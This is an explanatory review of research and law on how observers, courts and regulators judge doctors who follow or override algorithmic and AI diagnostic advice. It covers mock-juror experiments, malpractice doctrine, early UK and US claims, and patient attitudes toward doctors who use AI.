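# How observers blame professionals who follow or override algorithmic advice

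## What observers are asked to judge after an error made with a computer's advice

Doctors, auditors and other professionals often make decisions after seeing a computer's recommendation. Researchers call the system that produces the recommendation a decision aid, or just an aid, because the professional still makes the decision. The aid may be anything from a simple scoring rule to an AI model. When the decision is wrong and causes harm, patients, jurors and other onlookers judge whether the professional was at fault. Their judgment can depend on what the aid recommended and how the professional responded. Since 1993, psychologists, legal scholars and accounting researchers have run experiments to measure this effect, mainly in medicine and auditing.

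*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a recent experiment in which a team from Brown University, Penn State and Seton Hall's law school gave an invented case to 282 mock jurors, research participants who judge a case as a juror would. In the case, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms and has a CT scan to check for bleeding in the brain. An AI system flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist looks at the images and concludes that there is no bleed. The patient therefore receives t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots and makes a bleed worse. The radiologist has missed a bleed, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage and sues the radiologist. Each mock juror answered a single yes-or-no question about whether the radiologist met the duty of care to the patient.

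The radiologist in this case *overrode* the aid, meaning that he or she acted against its recommendation. Some older studies call this defying. *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo, 2006) compared a doctor who did this with three others, in written cases that all ended badly, and later experiments use some or all of the same four responses. In the brain scan example, all four radiologists miss the bleed. A radiologist who *agrees* with the aid sees no bleed, and the AI finds none either. One who *heeds* the aid suspects a bleed at first but reports none after learning that the AI has cleared the scan. Agreeing and heeding are the two ways of *following* an aid. The fourth radiologist has no aid.

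Observers often can't tell whether a professional followed a computer's advice or already agreed with it, because nobody knows what the professional thought before seeing it. Half of the 282 mock jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's flag already visible. The other half read that the radiologist had first interpreted the scan without the AI and then looked again with the flag, so only in this version was the radiologist's initial opinion on record.

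### Negligence, and why breach is the open question

A patient who sues for malpractice normally sues for negligence. According to *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* (Attaluri, Wirth and colleagues, 2023), an American plaintiff has to establish that the physician owed the patient a duty, that the physician breached it, that the patient suffered an injury, and that the breach caused the injury. The plaintiff needs to show only that this is more likely than not, a much lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial.

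Most of these elements are fairly easy to establish in the case of the missed bleed. Reading the scan was enough to give the radiologist a duty to the patient. The Massachusetts model jury instruction *Medical Malpractice* (2025) explains this with nearly the same example, a radiologist who interprets an x-ray and never meets the patient. The brain damage is the injury. For causation, jurors ask whether the same harm would have happened without the negligence. Here it presumably would not have, since a doctor who knew of the bleed would have withheld the drug.

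That leaves breach, which means falling below the *standard of care*. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 501. Standard of Care for Health Care Professionals* (2025), practitioners are negligent if they fail to use the skill, knowledge and care that other reasonably careful practitioners would use in the same or similar circumstances. The Massachusetts standard is the average qualified doctor in the specialty. Neither standard requires the best possible care, and the Massachusetts judge adds that more than one course of action may meet the standard.

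Courts have traditionally based the standard of care on what doctors in the specialty usually do. In 2024 the American Law Institute (ALI), a body of lawyers, judges and scholars whose restatements of American law are influential, shifted its definition towards care that similar clinicians would regard as competent. Many courts will still rely heavily on prevailing practice for now, according to ALI's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025). A computer aid complicates both versions of the standard because its advice may differ from what most doctors do. Some scholars have predicted, from legal doctrine alone, that fear of liability would keep physicians from taking such advice.

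The experiments focus on breach because the researchers can specify everything else in the scenario. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, told participants in the United States and Germany that the physician's decision had made the patient worse and that nobody disputed this. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision, which is close to the Californian wording. German law has much the same elements of duty, breach and causation, but in practice a court-appointed expert often decides whether the doctor met the required standard.

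Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006), in *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, mailed a filmed trial to jury-eligible adults and first asked whether the physician had met the standard of care, which is a question about breach. Only those who answered no then said how much punishment he deserved. The question in the brain-scan case, whether the radiologist "met" the duty of care, is also about breach, even though it uses the word "duty".

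These measures are not interchangeable. A yes-or-no answer resembles a verdict, but an average of 5 on a seven-point scale of reasonableness does not correspond to any particular chance of losing in court. A rating of deserved punishment measures a different judgment from either.

### Short written cases as experiments

Nearly all of this research uses *vignette experiments*. Researchers write a short case, vary one or two details, and randomly assign each reader to one version. Because the assignment is random, if the groups' average judgments differ by more than chance would explain, the varied detail is responsible.

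Researchers invent cases mainly because real ones are scarce. Most malpractice suits settle out of court and out of the public record, and those that reach trial take years, as the brain-scan researchers explain in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Jurors still matter in cases that settle because the two sides consider what a jury would probably have done when they bargain, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) observe in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*.

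A vignette leaves out much of what happens in a courtroom. Massachusetts jurors must take the standard of care from expert testimony, and the judge forbids them to substitute their own beliefs about what it should be. Someone who reads half a page online usually has little except such beliefs to go on. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that their participants heard no opposing experts, and Tacconelli and colleagues warn that judgments might differ from those in their single cancer case if the stakes, time pressure or room for discretion were different. The filmed trial is closer to a real one, but each version takes far more work to make. Vignettes are good at isolating the effect of a detail, such as whether the doctor followed the aid, but the absolute level of blame in any one of them is less reliable.

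### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Everyone who judges a malpractice case knows the outcome, which the doctor did not know when making the decision. The Massachusetts judge tells jurors that they must consider what the doctor knew or reasonably should have known at the time, and that a bad result alone is not evidence of negligence, but people find these instructions hard to follow.

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate the same decision as worse because it turned out badly. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) provides the standard demonstration. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Readers already know the risk, so they learn nothing about the quality of the decision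 from whether the man survived. The 20 students in the study still rated it 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

Those students read both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reran the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version, and the gap grew. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after failure. Even those who said that outcomes should not count showed the bias, and most participants did not say so. When asked whether one should take the outcome into account, people in every version averaged above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". That view is hard to reconcile with the Massachusetts judge's instructions to jurors.

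*Hindsight bias* is the tendency of people who know what happened to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. In a 1975 experiment that Baron and Hershey describe, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how a story had ended and asked them to guess what probability others, who did not know the ending, would give to it. Their guesses were higher than the probabilities those others actually gave. Radiology is especially exposed to this bias because the image is still there to look at. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who wrote widely on malpractice, as saying that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it for themselves, it is not easy to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist who missed it.

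Neither bias can by itself explain why observers would blame one response to an aid more than another, since in most of these experiments the patient comes to harm in every version. The biases may still contribute indirectly. Baron and Hershey suggest that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against the decision, and a flag from an AI system is such an argument, recorded before anything went wrong. They also found, with monetary gambles, that people thought less of a choice when the option not taken would have paid off. Observers can easily see such an option when a doctor overrides the aid or abandons their own first opinion to follow it, but not when doctor and aid agreed, because nobody had proposed an alternative.

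### What a harmful error implies about the aid

A further complication affects every result in this field. Suppose the question has two possible answers, bleed or no bleed, and the patient is harmed because the professional acted on the wrong one. The aid was then wrong if the professional followed it and right if the professional overrode it.

| | Professional followed the aid | Professional overrode the aid |
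|---|---|---|
| **Aid was right** | Usually no harm, so nobody sues | Harm: the professional dismissed a correct warning |
| **Aid was wrong** | Harm: the aid misled the professional, or shared the mistake | Usually no harm, so nobody sues |

Observers therefore compare a professional who followed a machine's wrong advice with one who rejected its correct advice. They never see the radiologist who overrode a false alarm and spared a patient needless treatment, because that patient has no complaint. The experiments follow the same pattern. Tobia and colleagues described a physician who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a chemotherapy dose, with harm to the patient each time. They note that the advice was wrong for the patient whenever the physician accepted it and correct whenever the physician rejected it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists,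 study finds* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment by the brain-scan team that included both harmful combinations. In some versions the AI and the radiologist both missed the abnormality, and in others the AI found it but the radiologist did not. A further version mentioned no AI, so readers could not tell whether a machine would have caught the problem.

The word "usually" in the table matters more for treatments than for diagnoses. An aid that recommended the bypass operation might be giving excellent advice, and 8% of the patients whose doctors followed it would still die. A scan either shows a bleed or does not, so the harm is much more closely tied to whether the aid was right. If the harm is the same in every case, a comparison between following and overriding then changes both the professional's conduct and the aid's accuracy, and random assignment cannot separate them.

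Observers who blame the overriding radiologist more are not necessarily irrational. Baron and Hershey allow that an outcome can fairly inform a judgment when the judge lacks facts that the decision-maker had, and a reader of the brain-scan case never sees the scan. If the AI found the bleed, that is some evidence that a careful person could have found it too, while a miss is some evidence that the bleed was faint. The radiologist also knew about the flag at the time, so a juror may properly ask what a careful colleague would have done on seeing it. But the radiologist could not know that this flag was correct. The strength of the warning depends on how often the system raises false alarms, and only some participants in the earlier Brown experiment received the AI's error rates.

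### Blame given harm and the chance of harm

Since each story already contains an injury, the experiments measure *blame given harm*: how likely observers are to find fault, or how severely they do so, once a patient has suffered. A doctor with a flagged scan on the screen faces a different uncertainty, because no one has yet come to harm and perhaps no one will. Tobia and colleagues separate the two quantities explicitly. Leaving aside whether the patient sues at all, they combine like this:

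chance of liability = chance of harm × chance of blame given harm

A doctor's expected liability depends on the chance of harm and the chance of blame given harm, and both can change with whether the doctor follows or overrides the advice. Overriding an aid that is nearly always right will injure more patients than following it. If the aid is often wrong and the doctor is good at spotting its errors, overriding may injure fewer, and the doctor could face less liability overall even if jurors judge the remaining injuries more harshly. A vignette measures only the chance of blame given harm, so it cannot establish on its own whether doctors have an incentive to follow or override. Tacconelli and colleagues acknowledge this about their own design and leave physicians to assess the chance of harm in each case. Tobia and colleagues imagine a physician whose AI system recommends the standard treatment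 but who is extremely confident that the treatment will hurt this patient. Accepting the advice would offer some protection in court, but they argue that a sufficiently high probability of harm could, and should, outweigh that protection.

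## What malpractice law implies, and what has reached courts and regulators

Legal scholars have tried to predict from existing doctrine how courts would treat a doctor who follows or overrides an aid. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, published in JAMA, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) sorted such cases by three facts: whether the aid recommended standard care, whether its advice was right for the patient, and whether the doctor followed it. If the usual dose of a drug is 100 milligrams, an aid that recommends 150 has not recommended standard care, but either dose could be wrong for a particular patient.

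| Aid's advice | Right for this patient? | Doctor's response | Injury? | Probable legal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Followed | No | Not liable |
| Standard care | Yes | Overrode | Yes | Liable |
| Standard care | No | Followed | Yes | Not liable |
| Standard care | No | Overrode | No | Not liable |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | Followed | No | Not liable |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | Overrode | Yes | Not liable |
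| Nonstandard care | No | Followed | Yes | Liable |
| Nonstandard care | No | Overrode | No | Not liable |

Four of the eight rows end in injury, and in those four the doctor's liability depends only on whether the patient received standard care. A doctor who gives the standard 100 milligrams is not liable, even if the aid correctly recommended 150 and the lower dose harms the patient, but one who gives 150 on the aid's advice is liable if that dose does harm. Following nonstandard advice can therefore add to a doctor's legal risk but never reduce it. Price and colleagues concluded that the safest course was to use AI to confirm a decision to give standard care, and to stay with standard care when the AI recommended something else. As MedTech Dive reported at the time, they worried that patients would then lose the benefit of systems that outperform doctors.

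The argument assumes that one treatment is standard, that a court can tell which, and that the aid's advice has no effect on what counts as standard. The last assumption was plausible in 2019, when few doctors used AI and a doctor who ignored it was doing what most others did. Price and colleagues themselves expected that AI might eventually become part of the standard of care.

The table also fits treatments better than diagnoses, because a drug has a usual dose but a brain scan has no usual answer. The standard of care for reading a scan is a way of working, and an AI system's flag is one more piece of information for the radiologist to consider. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) accordingly says that a clinician may be liable for misdiagnosis after following an incorrect recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting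 a correct one. The table covers the second case only if the advice happened to be standard. Tobia and colleagues built their experiment on the treatment scenarios, where the doctrine's predictions are clearest.

### If following the aid becomes the standard

While Price and colleagues worried that doctors would ignore good advice from a machine, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted pressure in the opposite direction that same year. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, they worried that doctors would stop questioning the machine's advice.

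They assume a machine that is demonstrably better than human doctors at some kind of diagnosis. Courts would then expect doctors to use it, and hospitals and physicians who relied on human diagnosis alone would face negligence claims when things went wrong. At first, a doctor and a machine together might do better than either alone, because they make different mistakes. As the machine improved, though, the doctor's interventions would lower the chance of a correct diagnosis more often than they raised it. A physician who overrode the machine would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk" as long as the machine alone was significantly more likely to be right.

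Froomkin and colleagues thought that this could eventually harm patients. Hospitals would need and train fewer diagnosticians. New entries in medical databases would mostly record the machine's diagnoses and what happened after doctors acted on them. If the machine consistently misread some set of symptoms, there would be few independent diagnoses to expose the mistake, and the same data would train its successors. They proposed changing the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a human doctor. They conceded that this would be expensive, since hospitals would have to pay for the machine without saving on physicians. They also recognized that individual overrides would remain a hard question, because keeping human judgment in use may benefit society even when the particular patient would be better off with the machine's answer.

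This prediction holds only if the machine really is better in ordinary clinics, if that can be proved in court, and if courts treat better average performance as a reason to require its use. The harm to patients also depends on the systems remaining hard to audit. Froomkin and colleagues acknowledged that cost could push hospitals the same way even without pressure from malpractice law, and that a country with a centrally run health system might find an administrative solution.

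The two predictions are compatible because they describe different stages. Once the aid's advice is the standard of care, only the first four rows of the table, where the advice is standard, still apply. In those rows, a doctor who follows the aid is never liable, while one who overrides it is liable if the advice was right. The safest course has changed from giving the usual treatment to following the aid, although the legal rule is the same.

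*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a 2026 article in the Medical Law Review, argues that a clinician who declines to defer to a machine that performs better on average is not automatically negligent. One reason is lasting uncertainty about how such machines perform in real clinical settings. More fundamentally, the legal test is what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances, and many AI systems give doctors little they can understand.

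A radiologist can be right to override an aid that is more accurate on average. Suppose an aid reads 950 of 1,000 scans correctly, a radiologist reads 900 correctly, and they never make the same mistake. They disagree on 150 scans, and the radiologist is right on 50 of those. Someone who knew only that they disagreed should side with the aid. But a radiologist who can see, for instance, that the patient moved during the scan may have good reason to think this scan is one of the 50. A court might not accept that reason if the aid turned out to be right. Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, warns that doctors may defer to AI against their own judgment because they expect courts to judge them, in hindsight, by what the AI was capable of.

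### Between a lay opinion and a verdict

Neither 2019 article relied on evidence about what jurors think. The experiments provide some, but several steps separate a mock juror's answer from a verdict, and some of those steps favour the doctor.

An American judge can end a case without a trial when no reasonable juror could find for the patient on the evidence. Suppose a doctor gave the usual 100 milligrams and rejected an algorithmic aid's correct recommendation of 150. If nobody disputed that 100 was standard, the judge would probably rule for the doctor, however many lay people thought the decision unreasonable.

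The two sides often dispute what the standard of care required. Each then calls medical experts to testify, and the jury has to choose between them. American law also gives the doctor some protection in these cases, because a doctor who followed the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession can avoid liability even if most colleagues would have acted differently. This slows the change that Froomkin and colleagues foresaw, since doctors who still work in the older way could defend themselves as a respectable minority for some time after most others have come to rely on an aid.

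If the case goes to a jury, the judge instructs the jurors in the law and they deliberate together, whereas participants in most vignette experiments answer alone and with little instruction. Researchers have no reliable way to predict a group's verdict from its members' separate opinions. If 60% of individuals would blame a defendant, the defendant's chance of losing is not necessarily 60%, because the majority may persuade the rest or a few holdouts may prevent a verdict.

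Most cases settle before reaching a jury, and both sides bargain based on what a jury would probably do. They also consider what the judge would do, so an insurer has little reason to pay more to avoid hostile jurors if it expects the judge to dismiss the case.

Lay opinion should therefore matter most where the standard of care is open to dispute, so mock-juror evidence is more informative about a missed bleed, where experts can disagree about whether a careful radiologist would have seen it, than about a doctor who gave a standard dose. It is also more informative about the United States than about countries where lay people have no part in the decision, such as England, where a judge decides clinical negligence claims without a jury.

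### Claims and complaints so far

Real cases could show which of these considerations matters most, but there are very few. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in late November that experts saw few established precedents for how AI might change malpractice liability in a field like radiology. No court is known to have decided whether a doctor should have followed or overridden an AI system's advice.

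The nearest case is the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, from May 2023, which involved heart-screening software. Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a family medicine clinic in August 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic's staff tested him and sent the measurements to HeartWise, a Texas company, whose employees entered them into a program that labelled each result normal or abnormal. The report labelled his heart ultrasound normal, and no doctor at HeartWise checked the output. A doctor at the clinic reviewed the report, and a nurse practitioner then, by his mother's account, told Sampson in effect that he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an abnormal heart rhythm, which the autopsy traced to a congenital heart muscle disease. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound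 images before Sampson died.

In the experiments' terms, the clinic followed an aid that was wrong, or at least did not detect the disease. Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial judge ended the case without a trial, and she appealed. The Supreme Court agreed that her negligence claim against HeartWise failed, but it revived a fraud claim against the company based on its advertising. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors, but only because they had never asked the trial judge to dismiss those claims. The court therefore did not consider whether relying on the report was a breach.

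News coverage has made the case sound more conclusive than it was. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, says the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left medical decisions to doctors. That can be true only of the negligence claim, since the fraud claim survived. The court also did not decide whether the doctors were at fault for trusting the software, and sent that question back to the trial court.

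British claims are at an even earlier stage. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, has received its first claims in which AI is identified as a possible factor in the patient's care. Daniel Sokol reported this in *Six rules for doctors using AI*, an opinion article that the BMJ published in September 2026, and Sánchez relayed it the following month. Sánchez doesn't say how many claims there were or what the clinicians did with the AI's output. Identifying AI as a possible factor also does not establish fault. In its guidance to hospitals, NHS Resolution describes AI as "relatively novel from a claims perspective" and asks them to report potential claims early.

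Professional regulators have published figures showing very few complaints about AI use. According to HSJ (2026), a British health policy journal, the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, received eight complaints in 2025 about doctors' alleged inappropriate use of AI and six more in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the eight 2025 complaints at an early stage and investigated the other two, and one of those investigations has since closed. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four such referrals in 2025 and one in the first half of 2026. "Inappropriate use" is a broad category, and the figures don't show whether any of the complaints was about a clinician who overrode correct advice.

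### What regulators, insurers and legislators have done

British lawyers have no precedents to follow, so they have turned to the general law of negligence. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what the doctor did. The later *Bolitho* case added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. Like the American respectable minority rule, the test protects doctors on both sides of a genuine disagreement.

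In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that gives guidance on how existing law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's commentary, applies the statement to medicine. It says a clinician who does not understand an AI tool, or who fails to oversee its output, may be negligent. A radiologist who declines to use a system that is effective at finding tumours may also be negligent, especially if the refusal cannot be logically defended. According to the commentary, *Bolam* is likely to remain central, so overriding an accurate system would not automatically be a breach.

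Clyde & Co also consider a clinician who reasonably relied on an AI tool that turned out to be wrong. The defence would argue that there was no breach, and the patient's claim against the clinician would fail. *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* (Pye, 2026) reports a warning that seems to conflict with this. Medical defence organisations, which advise and represent doctors, want them to treat AI as "just another tool" and not to expect a fault in it to excuse them. The two positions can be reconciled, because a doctor who relied on a defective tool may have a defence, but only if they relied on it carefully.

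A patient in that second situation might sue the developer instead, but English law makes this difficult. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective products, and software that is not part of a physical object may not count as a product, so the Act might cover a scanner with built-in AI but not a chatbot. In June 2026 the Medical Protection Society, one of the defence organisations, complained that this gap could leave clinicians with all the legal responsibility for a defective system, as New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reported. The Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, is considering whether to widen the definition of a product.

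Official guidance leaves the decision, and the responsibility for it, with the clinician. The GMC tells doctors that they are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. In June 2026 Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, reported that NHS Resolution was drafting guidance, which it has since published. The guidance advises clinicians to check an AI result before acting on it, as they would any other test, and notes that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for work done with AI. NHS Resolution expects patients to sue the hospital far more often than the developer. It lists likely points of dispute, including whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately and whether anyone disregarded the system's known limitations.

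It also asks clinicians to document their reasons for following or overriding a recommendation. For chatbots, Clyde & Co also want clinicians to record the prompt, how they applied the answer to the patient, and why they agreed with it. Records like these could also show whether the clinician had formed an opinion before seeing the advice.

In practice, doctors who disagree with an AI tool may have to do more paperwork than those who agree. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means reassuring the patient and justifying in writing the decision not to take a biopsy, which gives the doctor a reason to order one that is unrelated to the nodule.

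Legislators have done little to settle who is at fault. *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (American Journal of Managed Care, 2026) found no federal statute that divides responsibility between physicians and AI systems, and American malpractice law still holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI. The state measures it describes address other problems. Oregon stops AI systems from using titles such as "nurse", and Illinois restricts AI in therapy. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall and a member of the brain-scan team, told the journal that software companies usually have little exposure in these cases, which leaves individual practitioners in hospitals "holding the bag".

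The European Union came closer to legislating on fault with its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for patients to prove that an AI system had harmed them. Iong notes that the EU has withdrawn the proposal. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of most medical AI, but it mainly sets duties for those who build and deploy the systems. Sánchez reports that the duties for most AI-enabled medical devices will not apply until August 2028.

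In early November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, issued a brief that gave physicians, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The following week, Bettelheim reported, the AMA called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Under its proposal, hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors, and AI companies would have to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. One of the AMA's examples is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results that the physician could not check.

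Such a shield would most naturally protect doctors who followed bad advice. A doctor who overrode good advice could hardly blame the product for the injury, and would still face an ordinary malpractice claim. Unless legislators also protected reasonable overrides, the law would give doctors a new reason to follow the aid.

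## Early experiments on doctors' diagnostic aids: written cases and a filmed trial

More than a decade before Price, Froomkin and their co-authors made their predictions about the law, psychologists were testing how people judge doctors who use decision aids. The aids were much simpler than current AI systems. Most were programs that suggested a diagnosis, and one was a scoring rule that added up a patient's symptoms.

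In 2006 Pezzo published two experiments on how people judge a doctor's diagnosis. In the first, 59 undergraduates read about a doctor who either used a diagnostic aid or had none, and who turned out to be either right or wrong. *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2023) describes the materials in more detail. In every version, the doctor was thorough, considering several possible causes and ordering a series of tests. When there was an aid, it was right more often than doctors in general, and the doctor followed it.

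When the diagnosis was wrong and the patient came to harm, students thought the doctor less negligent if he had followed the aid than if he had worked without one. When the diagnosis was right, they thought less highly of the decision if the doctor had used the aid. Pezzo suggested that people give the computer some of the credit for a good outcome and some of the blame for a bad one. But the 59 students were split among four versions, so only about 15 read each one, and only those who read about a wrong diagnosis rated negligence.

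The students may also have taken the aid's answer as evidence of how hard the case was, as readers of the brain-scan case might. A wrong answer from the aid would then help excuse the doctor's mistake, and a correct one would make the doctor's success less impressive. Dividing credit and blame between the doctor and the aid would produce the same ratings, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

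A case in which the doctor overrides the aid's correct answer is a better test. If readers treat that answer as evidence about the case, they should blame this doctor more than one who had no aid. If they only divide the blame between doctor and computer, they should blame the two doctors equally, because the computer made no mistake.

Pezzo made this comparison in the second experiment, with 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates. A diagnostic error had led to a patient's death, and the doctor had agreed with the aid, heeded it, overridden it, or had no aid. Participants found less fault with the doctors who agreed with or heeded the aid, and about as much fault with the doctor who overrode it as with the one who had none. That fits the idea of divided blame better, although an experiment of this size could miss a small increase in blame for overriding the aid.

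Participants were more lenient with a doctor who gave up a better first opinion to heed the aid than with one who made the same mistake unaided. This is surprising, because Baron and Hershey's finding about rejected options suggests that giving up the better opinion should attract extra blame.

The medical students made each judgment twice, once for themselves and once as they thought a layperson would. Their own judgments were less harsh than the undergraduates', but they guessed lay opinion accurately. They could therefore know, without having read any research on the subject, that following an aid might protect them.

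### An aid that nobody consults

*Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid* (Pezzo, Nash and colleagues, 2021) compared a doctor who had an aid but didn't consult it with a doctor in a story that mentioned no aid. Participants saw no significant difference in the two doctors' competence, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong.

The same experiment included a car mechanic to test whether participants were deferring to the doctor's expertise. Participants judged the mechanic more negligent than the doctor overall. But as with the doctor, they did not judge him more harshly for not using the aid, and after a bad outcome they thought he was more competent if he had not used it. Deference to doctors therefore can't fully explain why participants didn't penalize the doctor for not using the aid.

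In a second experiment, Pezzo and colleagues made it harder to excuse the doctor for not using the aid. Students imagined being jurors in a malpractice trial over a missed diagnosis that had left the patient with life-changing complications. They read that the aid was more accurate than the doctor. Some learned that the doctor had not consulted it because he didn't trust it, and others learned that he thought he already knew what it would recommend. Students rated the doctor who distrusted the aid lower than the one who thought he knew its recommendation, but they rated neither lower than a doctor in a story without an aid.

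In two further versions, the doctor consulted the aid. Students gave him high ratings when he followed its wrong advice and low ratings when he ignored its correct advice. These results suggest that a doctor who intends to rely on his own judgment anyway would do better not to ask the computer, because jurors would then have no correct advice on record to hold against him. This would change if jurors came to expect doctors to use such systems, as Froomkin and colleagues predicted. Students' answers from 2021 or earlier are a poor guide to whether that has happened since.

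### Following an aid before anyone knows the outcome

All of these participants knew how the case had ended when they judged the doctor, so they also knew whether the aid had been right. Nurek and Kostopoulou avoided this problem by asking for people's opinions both before and after revealing the patient's illness.

The 730 British adults in the study imagined seeing a family doctor about stomach pain and constipation. The doctor consults an NHS-approved program, which lists several possible causes. Most are harmless but one is serious, and the program recommends a test to rule it out. The doctor then either orders the test or doesn't.

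Participants were much more satisfied with the doctor who followed the recommendation, even before they learned what was wrong with them. The difference was 14 to 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, depending on whether the test was invasive. Neither outcome bias nor knowledge that the aid was right can explain this difference, because participants did not yet know the outcome.

The difference grew to between 26 and 31 points when the illness turned out to be serious. When it turned out to be harmless, participants still preferred the doctor who had ordered the test, by 9 to 17 points, even though the doctor who overrode the aid had hurt no one. Malpractice experiments leave out this kind of case.

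However, a simpler explanation than deference to the program is that worried patients may want a test whoever suggests it. Following the program always meant testing for a serious disease, and overriding it always meant not testing. The preference for the doctor who followed the program was also stronger among participants who were more worried. Nurek and Kostopoulou did not include a version in which the program advised against a test and the doctor ordered one anyway. They also asked about satisfaction, which is a different question from whether a doctor was negligent. Their participants were well educated, with 81% holding a university degree.

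### Patients' opinion of doctors who use a computer

Pezzo's students gave lower ratings for a correct diagnosis when it was made with an aid, which raises a different problem for doctors. Most consultations don't end in a harmful error, but if patients think less of a doctor who uses a computer, they will do so even when everything goes well.

Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, ran four experiments on how people judge doctors who use such aids. In the first two, students imagined being patients with a possible broken ankle or a possible blood clot in a deep vein. They read about a doctor who used no aid, one who used an unspecified computer aid, or one who used a computer aid from a prestigious medical centre. They rated the consultation on five criteria, of which the researchers considered the doctor's diagnostic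 ability the most important. The third experiment repeated the ankle comparison with 74 real patients in a clinic waiting room.

Participants always rated the doctor without an aid highest for diagnostic ability, even when a prestigious medical centre was named. The fourth experiment had the same result with 131 third- and fourth-year medical students. Some read about a doctor who followed the aid, others about one who treated the patient more aggressively than it recommended, and others about one who treated the patient less aggressively. The unaided doctor received higher ratings than all three. Medical training evidently did not remove the prejudice, if it is one. Doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis may be more likely to look for help, in which case consulting an aid would be evidence about the doctor.

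Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013), in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, tested whether patients think less of doctors who use computer aids because those doctors need advice. They compared a doctor who used a computer aid with one who asked an expert colleague. Participants rated an unaided doctor more favourably than the one who used the computer, but not more favourably than the one who asked a colleague. Patients apparently object to the advice coming from a machine rather than to the doctor needing it.

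Shaffer and colleagues then looked at which patients object most. People's attitudes to statistics were unrelated to their opinion of doctors who used an aid, so discomfort with numbers doesn't seem to be the cause. People who believed more strongly that they controlled their own health had a less favourable opinion of care that involved an aid. The researchers measured these traits rather than assigning them at random, so the belief may accompany the dislike without causing it.

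People are much more used to computers now, and one might expect the effect to have disappeared. It hasn't. In January 2025, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults invented advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements differed only in whether they mentioned AI and what the doctor used it for. These are the average ratings on five-point scales:

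| | No mention of AI | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competence** | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| **Trustworthiness** | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| **Empathy** | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| **Willingness to make an appointment** | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every use of AI, even for administrative work unrelated to diagnostic skill, lowered every rating. The differences were small, at most about half a point.

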